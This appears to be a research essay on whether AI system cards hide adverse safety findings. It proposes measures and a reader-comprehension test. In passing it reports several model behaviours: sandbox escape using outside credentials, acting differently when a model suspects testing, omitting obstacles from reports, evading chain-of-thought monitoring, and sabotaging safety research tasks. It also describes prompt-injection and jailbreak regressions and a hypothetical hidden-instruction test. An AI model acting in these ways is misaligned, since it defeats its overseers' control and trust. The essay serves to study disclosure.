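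Developers also have reasons to want to make a favourable impression. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market in November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But it is less clear in a system card than in an annual report which results are favourable. A high profit is good news for any company, while a high score on a hacking test shows that a model is both more capable and more dangerous. Anthropic wrote in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the two had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, which might attract customers but worry regulators.

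AI developers have even more freedom over wording than companies do in annual reports, because no equivalent of accounting standards defines their terms. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about whether people can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. All three report results, but Anthropic defines some measures differently, which makes comparison difficult. Two of the paper's authors assigned the audit's scores, and no independent raters repeated the scoring.

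Readers of system cards have a lot to read. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that four developers released between 9 and 18 November. Some of these models share a card, but a card can exceed 200 pages. A few people read the cards closely for everyone else, much as analysts read 10-Ks. One is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Fable and Mythos 5.2* under the name thezvi. There is little evidence on how much of the cards other readers read.

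### No audited earnings

The premise about bad news is the weakest. Li compared readability with profit, which he could take from audited accounts. Every company had to calculate profit by rules it did not write, and the result was a sum of money he could compare across companies and years.

System cards have nothing comparable. The developer decides which tests to run, how to score them and which results to publish, and it can change the tests from one model to the next. The results also have no common unit, so if a new model gives worse answers about self-harm but resists hackers better, it isn't obvious whether it has improved overall.

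Suppose one developer reports 80 tests, and its new model did worse than its previous one on 12 of them. Another reports 20 tests, with worse results on 2. The first seems to have more bad news, at 15 per cent against 10 per cent. But the second may have run 80 tests and left out 60, or may never have looked for the problems that the first one found. In an annual report, a company can't make its profit look better by choosing not to calculate it.

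### Substitutes for bad news

Researchers could compare a card's summary with the test results behind it. This works best when a developer repeats the same test. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security. A summary that called this a large improvement would match the figures. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

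An advantage of risk thresholds is that developers define them beforehand. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But the developer still decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and the evidence can be ambiguous.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI doubling the pace of the company's research and development. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not reach it. A few days before the model's release, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own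 development?*. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic therefore could not be confident that it was below 2.

He seems right about the confidence, but the 1.9 is the total speed-up, while the threshold concerns only the part due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The simplest calculation then gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, and the top of the interval gives 1 + 0.8 × 1.8, or about 2.4. METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. A researcher could therefore defend either answer on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

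The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met this threshold. Mowshowitz quotes the passage, in which Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The statements in the card and the S-1 can therefore both be true, but someone who read only the card would have missed a significant fact about the company.

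Later incidents are useful for checking a card because they don't depend on its wording. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Comparing a card with later incidents is like comparing an optimistic press release with the next year's earnings, and it has the same weakness, since an honest forecast can turn out wrong. Serious incidents are also rare, more likely with widely used models, and often known to outsiders only because the developer disclosed them.

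Findings by outside evaluators come closest to an audit. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which is separate from its system cards. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer.

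These evaluators depend on the developer for access, and sometimes for permission to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. That is a reasonable argument, but outsiders can't judge whether it justifies each redaction.

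### How complete the documents are

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the public documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. For each topic, software searched for relevant material, and three language models decided by majority vote whether the topic was covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Safety tests and critical risks made up 45 per cent of the total score.

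Developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most others scored below 60. The largest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points (four per model), or 74 per cent. They lost 62 per cent of the points for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 58 per cent for child safety.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, shows very different results. In its December 2025 edition, the average developer scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had revised the questions in between. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. xAI's two scores probably differ so much because the two projects asked about different things. Much more of the index covers training data, computing power and how people use the models,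 which developers seldom discuss in detail.

Neither score measures honesty. In the Atlas, a detailed but misleading account of a jailbreak test (an attempt to get around a model's refusals) would get full marks, while the statement "we did not test for this" would get few or none.

### How well the claims hold together

Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, examined the argument of one card. Two annotators identified every claim that the GPT-5 system could or couldn't do something, or that OpenAI had reduced a threat. They then worked out the requirement each claim was meant to satisfy, and settled differences with a third expert in about ten hours of meetings. They found 74 claims and 22 requirements, none of which OpenAI had explicitly stated as requirements.

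Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned chemical and biological capabilities, while only one supported the requirement that the system be fair. OpenAI's support for another requirement, on users' emotional dependency, amounted to a promise of further research, which nobody can test. The study does not establish why the argument is thin in these places. OpenAI may have written most about biology because it considered that the gravest risk. The annotators wrote the requirements, so a gap does not necessarily mean that OpenAI failed to meet a standard it had accepted.

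Samadi read eight documents from four developers and judged them by whether a reader could follow the steps from a test result to the decision to release. He found OpenAI's o1 card careful in one respect, because OpenAI warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk. He was more critical of scorecards, such as the one giving GPT-4o a "medium" overall risk rating, because readers may remember the label and forget how the developer arrived at it.

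The CAISS researchers compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the reporting and did not test the models. They rated Anthropic above the other two companies for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained on the questions used to test it. But they found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

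The researchers' most serious criticism was that Anthropic had reported safety regressions quietly, under a reassuring headline. The UK institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the problem was industry-wide.

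### Leaving out and playing down

A system card with no figure for energy use, or with a marked redaction, is incomplete. Neither omission is obfuscation, because obfuscation requires the bad news to appear somewhere in the document.

The card only partly supports the CAISS criticism, which is about obfuscation. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that the models "perform similarly to our previous models" on user wellbeing and related topics. Two sentences later it reported "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The opening is more favourable than the details, but readers of the summary did not have to search for the bad news.

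The launch announcement is more selective than the card, much as an earnings press release is more selective than a 10-K. In the announcement, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in its own automated assessment as low and similar to that of an earlier model, and referred readers to the card for the other tests. This may well have been true, since an average can stay the same while one result gets much worse. The sevenfold increase is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could be a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent or from 10 to 70 per cent.

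The clearest evidence of playing down comes from a case where outsiders saw two versions of the same text. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The public statement therefore gave Anthropic's best guess but left out its uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

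Studies of annual reports have lacked this comparison between private and public versions. A private version shows what the writer was willing to tell a better-informed reader, although it may still be biased. One sentence from one developer can't establish a general pattern, but the method would work on any document that exists in both versions.

### How developers explain failures

Researchers would have to adapt the coding they use on shareholder letters before applying it to system cards. In the summary of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic wrote that changes to the standing instructions for its chatbot had largely dealt with the self-harm regressions. This describes a remedy but gives no cause for a coder to mark as internal or external. Walter Aerts found something similar in Belgian directors' reports that explained bad results in accounting terms.

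Blaming outside factors can also count against the developer. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic attributed teams' operational problems in a biology trial of Mythos 5.2 partly to the surrounding software and tools instead of the model. That would look like an excuse for weak results in a letter to shareholders. But weak results are reassuring when the test is whether a model could help make weapons, and if Anthropic is right about the cause, the model may be more dangerous than it appeared.

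### Damaging findings that developers volunteer

Developers do report bad news, often prominently. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6.2 includes several examples, which Mowshowitz quotes in a separate review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also saw regressions in resistance to jailbreaks and responded by adjusting what the models refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, praised OpenAI for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly.

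Anthropic also wrote in the summary of the Opus 5.5 card that, without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated as an agent. A chairman would be very unlikely to write on the second page of a letter to shareholders that the company's new product had performed worst in a safety test.

These admissions are strong evidence against the idea that cards simply hide bad news. They don't show that the developers disclosed everything, or gave each finding the emphasis it deserved. Developers may also be candid because outside testers might publish the result anyway, and because a warning on record helps them if something later goes wrong.

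Sometimes disclosure also leads to a correction. In the original *System Card* for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's help with building competing AI models, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The CAISS researchers criticised Anthropic for not telling users when the limits applied. Anthropic later replaced the hidden safeguards with a switch to an older model and recorded the change in the card's change log.

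### Legal duties in December 2026

Until recently, developers published system cards almost entirely by choice. Several jurisdictions now regulate them or similar documents.

| Rule | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a report with each new frontier model, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
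| EU code of practice | Send the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable | Applies to developers that have signed it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Duties similar to California's, with faster reporting of safety incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Audits | Begin in 2028 |

California's ban on misleading statements resembles Rule 10b-5 but covers much less. It concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A misleading sentence about how a chatbot responds to one suicidal user would probably fall outside it. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but readers can't sue under the law. If a card misled investors,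 Rule 10b-5 could apply as well.

SB 53 also helps readers distinguish disclosed omissions from undisclosed ones. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

The EU code requires developers to explain more of their reasoning. In the model report, a developer must state the conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold. Mowshowitz asks what result in Anthropic's biology and cyber tests would have changed the company's mind, and a statement of this kind would partly answer him. But the full report goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

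The audits in Illinois could supply some of the independent evidence that researchers lack, depending on what the auditors have to check. An auditor might confirm that a developer followed its own safety procedures without checking whether the summary of its system card fairly describes the test results.

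## Measuring length, hedging and specificity in AI system cards

So far, people measuring system cards have mostly counted pages. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, contrasts 6 pages of assessment for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in June 2024 with over 200 pages for its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This exaggerates the change, because the 6 pages are only the assessment while the 200 are the whole card.

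### Page counts since 2023

No published series seems to cover several developers over time, so the table below combines separate counts. Khuu and colleagues counted pages for ten OpenAI cards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers in mid-2025 in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The later Anthropic figures come from write-ups of single cards: *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page, so it has no fixed page count.

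| Developer | Model | Date | Pages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 6 (assessment only) | Workroom Productions |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 122 | Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 | *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Over 200 | Workroom Productions |
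| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 | All Things How |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 | Bike4Mind |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Over 200 | *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2023 | 60 | Khuu and colleagues |
| OpenAI | o1 | 2024 | 52 | Khuu and colleagues |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 2025 | 33 | Khuu and colleagues |
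| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 60 | Khuu and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 5 | Khuu and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 27 | Khuu and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | 31 | Khuu and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Web page | OpenAI |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 17 | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 14.5 | Future of Life Institute |
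| DeepSeek | R1 | 2025 | 22 | Future of Life Institute |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | 2024 | 12.5 | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 2025 | No card found | Future of Life Institute |

Reported page counts for the same card vary slightly. The blogger Simon Willison gives 120 pages for Anthropic's Claude 4 card, and Khuu and colleagues give both 60 and 64 for GPT-5's. These differences hardly matter when cards range from 5 to 319 pages.

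Anthropic's cards have grown quickly. Willison noted that the Claude 4 card was nearly three times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 2.6 times longer again. OpenAI's cards did not grow between 2023 and early 2026. The GPT-5.1 card is only five pages long, presumably because OpenAI had just documented GPT-5. The figures for Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu are from mid-2025 or earlier, so those developers may write more now. xAI has published documentation since Grok 3, and Mamirov and colleagues reviewed what it wrote about Grok 4.1.

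Short documents also differ in what they contain. The Future of Life Institute counted about 10 pages on safety tests and dangerous capabilities in Google's 17-page document, 3 in Meta's 14.5 pages and 1 in Zhipu's 12.5. DeepSeek's 22 pages had no safety tests. Google published further results in a separate 45-page paper, so the length of its card understates how much it disclosed.

*Why Claude Opus 4.7 System Card is 232 Pages* attributes the card's length to nine areas of risk and capability, each with its own methods, outside checks, examples of failures and comparisons with two other models. If so, most of the pages contain information, but a reader with only an hour could still miss the bad news.

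Nobody seems to have published a count of hedging, tone or specificity in system cards. Khuu and colleagues, who describe the cards as "largely unaddressed in the literature", found vague passages in the GPT-5 card but didn't count them. One passage referred to 12 independent experts whom OpenAI did not identify. Samadi used close reading, not counts, to examine how developers express uncertainty. The nearest measurement is in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 48 reports from online tools that tell companies their duties under the EU's AI Act and found that the reports often used uncertain or conditional language.

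### Choosing and cleaning the documents

A study of system cards should start with documents that serve the same purpose, such as the main card for each major new model. It should group cards for small updates separately, because otherwise GPT-5.1's five-page card would look like a sudden loss of openness. If a developer splits its results between a card and a longer report, the study should combine the two documents.

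The researcher also needs to save a dated copy of each card, because developers edit cards after release. Anthropic published its Opus 4.6 card in February 2026 and edited it the same month, correcting a test score and changing "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in its description of a commitment. OpenAI expanded the limitations in its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publishing it, which would change a hedge count.

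Both companies recorded these edits in a change log, but readers can't rely on developers to do so. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) covers the safety frameworks of twelve developers, the policies in which they commit to tests and safeguards. Developers had altered the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label. Zhu therefore stored each file with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

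Next, the researcher moves tables, transcripts and appendices to a separate file. Transcripts are mostly model output, and a "maybe" in that output shouldn't count as hedging by the developer. The researcher still needs the tables to count the tests and identify which results got worse.

Section headings are a poor guide to content, so it is safer to match sections by what they contain. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation they analysed, including 97 for information about how to use a model. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 opened with an "Abstract", but its card for Opus 4.8, three months later, opened with an "Executive summary". A program that searched only for abstracts would miss the summary in the later card.

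### Six measures

Before measuring anything, the researcher has to define an adverse finding. A workable definition is a repeated test on which the new model did worse than the previous one by more than chance would explain. Six measures can then follow:

1. **Length**: the logarithm of the number of words of prose.
2. **Hedging**: hedging words per 1,000 words, from a list fixed in advance.
3. **Specificity**: results, sample sizes and named tests per claim.
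4. **Similarity**: the Jaccard similarity between this card and the previous one, as used on annual reports.
5. **Summary gap**: the percentage of favourable findings that the summary mentions, minus the percentage of adverse findings that it mentions.
6. **Position**: the number of words before the card first mentions a finding, divided by the total number of words.

Li used the logarithm of document length to limit the influence of a few huge documents, and the same reason applies here. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined over 1.2 million model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The cards averaged 436 words, but the median was 238 and the longest had about 2.8 million.

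To measure specificity, coders have to agree on what a claim is. Khuu and colleagues used a definition for the GPT-5 card that covers capabilities and mitigated threats and is fairly easy to apply. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) uses a broader one that includes anything implying that a model is acceptably safe. This would catch more reassuring language, but coders would probably disagree more often. The framework also gives partial credit for redacted evidence if the developer explains what it withheld and why, which seems fair. It scores the quality of the documentation separately from confidence in the evidence, since a claim full of numbers can rest on a test that nobody outside the company has seen.

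High similarity can mean that the developer reuses standard text. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) started with 4,546 model cards that had sections on risk. Removing 367 with no risk information, and then the duplicates, left 322. These were mostly not cards for leading models, but leading developers repeat themselves too. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card for those models, calls Anthropic's three previous cards "very similar documents" and skips over what had not changed much. Readers who skip familiar paragraphs could miss a small but important edit.

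A word count also can't detect a missing test. To find missing tests, a researcher can list every test in the previous card, look for each in the new one, and record whether the developer mentioned dropping any that are absent. Zhu did this for 710 commitments in the safety frameworks. The developers' accounts of their revisions did not fully identify 64 per cent of the material changes, including 70 per cent of those that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. They did not identify 30 per cent of the material changes even in general terms. The difference between weakened and strengthened commitments is consistent with developers playing down unfavourable changes, but Zhu designed the coding rules and judged the disputed cases, and no one else coded the changes independently.

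A summary has to omit most findings, both favourable and adverse, so the summary gap compares the share of each that it mentions. Suppose a card has 60 favourable findings and 20 adverse ones, and its summary mentions 15 of the favourable findings and 2 of the adverse ones. The shares are 25 per cent and 10 per cent, so the gap is 15 percentage points.

This measure would not settle Simula's criticism of the Fable 5 card, because the self-harm regressions are in Anthropic's summary and would count as included. Coders should therefore also record what comes first in the summary. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card's summary, Anthropic put the reassurance and the unfavorable comparison in the same sentence, writing that the model posed very low alignment risk, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

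### Two accounts of the same failed test

Suppose a developer tests whether its model obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The test is called WebTrap. The new model obeys them on 46 of 200 pages, and its predecessor obeyed them on 18. Here is a clear account of the result:

> The model failed WebTrap, our test of resistance to hidden instructions. It followed them on 46 of 200 web pages, compared with 18 for the previous model. Our filters may block these attacks, but we have not tested that yet.

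And here is a vague one:

> Resistance to adversarial content was generally comparable to that of earlier models, although performance may be somewhat lower in certain agentic environments. This could partly reflect the difficulty of the evaluation, and additional safeguards are expected to mitigate potential issues.

Suppose also that the previous card said, "Resistance to adversarial content was generally comparable to that of earlier models, and additional safeguards are expected to mitigate potential issues," and that both new cards are 60,000 words long. The developer with the clear account first reports the result in the summary, at word 600, while the other developer first mentions it at word 42,000.

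| Measure | Clear account | Vague account |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 41 | 40 |
| Fog index | 8.4 | 22.0 |
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 24 | 175 |
| Specific items per claim | 2.0 | 0 |
| Similarity to the previous card's passage | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| In the summary | Yes | No |
| Position | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The hedge list for this example is "may", "could", "generally", "somewhat", "partly", "expected" and "potential". The vague account uses all seven in 40 words, and the clear one uses only "may". Each account makes two claims, one about the model's resistance and one about safeguards. The clear account has four specific items: the two results, the sample size and the name of the test. All four support the claim about resistance, so even the clear account gives no evidence for its claim about safeguards. Averaging the scores for the two claims can hide this, which is a reason to keep the score for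 each claim.

Length does not distinguish the two accounts. The other measures do, but they would not always agree in a real card. A developer could put the clear account on page 200, or add three irrelevant numbers to the vague one.

### How long a card should be

A long card is suspicious only if it is longer than its contents require. A researcher could estimate the expected length with a regression:

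log(words) = a + b × log(number of tests) + c × risk areas + d × legal requirements + e × adverse share + developer + residual

The adverse share is the proportion of repeated tests on which the model did worse, and "developer" is a separate constant for each company, so the equation compares each company's cards with one another. The coefficient of interest is e. If e were 0.5, a card with 30 per cent adverse results would be about 10.5 per cent longer than one with 10 per cent, all else being equal. For a 50,000-word card, that would be about 5,000 more words.

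Even a precise estimate of e would be hard to interpret. If a developer ran extra tests to bury the bad results, the equation would count the added text as necessary, because it controls for the number of tests. The equation also can't separate the effect of California's reporting duty from that of anything else that changed in January 2026, because the duty took effect for all large developers at the same time. The EU code's effect is easier to isolate because only some developers have signed it.

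A better design compares results within the same card:

log(words about a test) = a + e × adverse + risk area + card + residual

Here "adverse" is 1 if the model did worse on that test and 0 otherwise, and "card" is a constant for each document. That constant removes the effect of anything that applies to the whole card, such as its template, its lawyers or the developer's usual style. The researcher can run the same equation with hedging, specificity or position in place of length. Twenty cards with 80 repeated tests each would give 1,600 results. These would not be fully independent, since one team may have written many of the write-ups, so the margins of error should allow for similarity between results from the same card.

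### What each explanation predicts

Each measure is useful only if obfuscation and added information predict different results for it. The table shows what each predicts for adverse findings compared with favourable ones from similar tests.

| Measure | If the developer obfuscates | If the developer adds information | Can it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | More words | More words, because a failure needs explaining | No |
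| Fog index | Harder | Harder, because the explanation is technical | No |
| Hedging | More hedges even when the result is clear | More hedges only when the evidence is weak | Yes, if coders rate the evidence |
| Specificity | Fewer specific items per claim | As many or more | Yes |
| Similarity to the previous card | Old wording stays after the result changes | Wording changes with the result | Partly |
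| Summary | Mentioned less often | Mentioned as often as equally important good news | Yes |
| Position | Later | No later | Yes |
| Readers' understanding | Improves when someone rewrites the text plainly | Improves little, or gets worse if the rewrite is shorter | Yes |

Both explanations predict longer text and harder words, so a 319-page card is not evidence for either. Specificity is probably the best measure to start with, because a developer that wants to explain a failure has little reason to leave out how often the model failed. A developer might still withhold details of a successful attack to avoid helping others repeat it, so the comparison should use tests whose results are safe to publish.

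The prediction for similarity is weaker because a developer can hide a bad result either by rewriting the passage or by leaving it unchanged. A researcher would have to read the passages that changed most and the unchanged ones where the result got worse.

### Threats to validity

Few system cards exist. If a researcher had 40 and split them evenly between those with many adverse results and those with few, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, by a standard power calculation. Li's gap in Fog scores for the management discussion was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would take about 250 cards in each group to detect. This is a strong reason to compare results within cards.

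Developers also have their own writing styles. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the text of cards for downloadable models clustered by developer, and that the use of safety keywords depended more on who wrote the card than on the model's popularity or technical features. A comparison of Anthropic with Meta would therefore mostly measure house style. The study also found cards with disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" that didn't describe any tests. If a developer repeated such a disclaimer in every card, it would raise each card's hedge count regardless of the model's test results.

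Many hedges are accurate. If a model fails 2 of 20 trials and its predecessor failed 1, the evidence supports saying only that the model may have got worse. Coders should rate the strength of the evidence without seeing the developer's wording, so that they can identify hedges attached to clear results. Word lists also miss some important hedges. In its revised Astra card, OpenAI wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which contains none of the words on the list used for WebTrap.

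In system cards, as in annual reports, the Fog index counts familiar long words such as "evaluation" as hard. System cards also contain short technical terms that the index wrongly counts as easy. "Scaffold" has only two syllables, but few people outside the field know that it means the software around a model. Comparing passages about the same risk area reduces the error from familiar long words, but not the error from short technical terms. A short list of terms that readers could not define in a test would be more useful than a syllable count.

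AI models may write some of the text in system cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) compared 48 model cards with versions generated by a program called MCGenie. Corresponding sections had an average similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same meaning. Similarity was lower for sections that needed interpretation or synthesis than for those with simple facts. If developers use software like this for system cards, the hedge count will partly reflect how often the drafting model hedges. The wording of good and bad results could also become more alike, even if the developer still leaves the bad ones out of the summary. Measures of omission and position should be less affected because they depend on what the developer chooses to report and where.

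The same problem can affect the coding. Zhu used a Claude model for the first pass, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote nine of the framework versions in the study. Repeated runs of the same model agreed closely, but they would share any bias the model has. A study of system cards should use models from at least two developers and have people code a random sample without seeing the AI's answers.

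### A comprehension test

Every measure in the table of predictions except the last describes the text, not what readers understand. To find out whether heavy hedging or low specificity hides anything, researchers would have to test people who use system cards, such as journalists, policy staff and employees who choose AI models for a business.

The test could work as follows:

1. Choose ten adverse and ten favourable findings from real cards.
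2. Have an expert rewrite each passage in plain language with the same facts, including the uncertainty.
3. Have a second expert check that the rewrite adds and omits nothing.
4. Randomly give each reader the original or the rewritten passages.
5. Before asking for any opinion of the model, ask whether it did better or worse than its predecessor, by roughly how much, and how sure the developer was.

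Almost any text gets clearer when someone rewrites it, so the test needs the favourable findings as a control. Suppose readers of the originals correctly answer 75 per cent of the questions about favourable findings and 50 per cent of those about adverse ones, while readers of the rewrites correctly answer 80 and 78 per cent. Rewriting then raises scores by 5 points for favourable findings and 28 for adverse ones. This would be good evidence that the original wording, not the difficulty of the subject, kept readers from understanding the adverse findings. If the subject were the problem, the adverse findings would still be harder to understand than the favourable ones after rewriting.

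The researchers would need about 115 readers in each of the four groups to detect that 23-point difference reliably if each person answered one question. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number of readers needed, but less than proportionally, because a careful reader tends to do well on all of them.

The researchers could then check whether each measure predicts readers' mistakes. If readers made more errors on passages with fewer specific items, specificity would be a reasonable substitute for testing people. If they made no more errors on heavily hedged passages than on others, and judged the developer's confidence correctly, the hedges would be conveying the developer's uncertainty, and the researchers should not count them as a sign of obfuscation.

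Short passages can't test position or length, so a second group of readers should get a whole card and 20 minutes to answer the same questions. Half of them could use an AI model to search it, as many real readers probably do. If those readers found a result on page 200 as easily as one on page 2, its position would matter much less than the table implies. AI safety specialists should take the test too. If they understood the original passages and other readers did not, the wording might suit its technical audience, and the developer could add a plain summary for everyone else without shortening the card.
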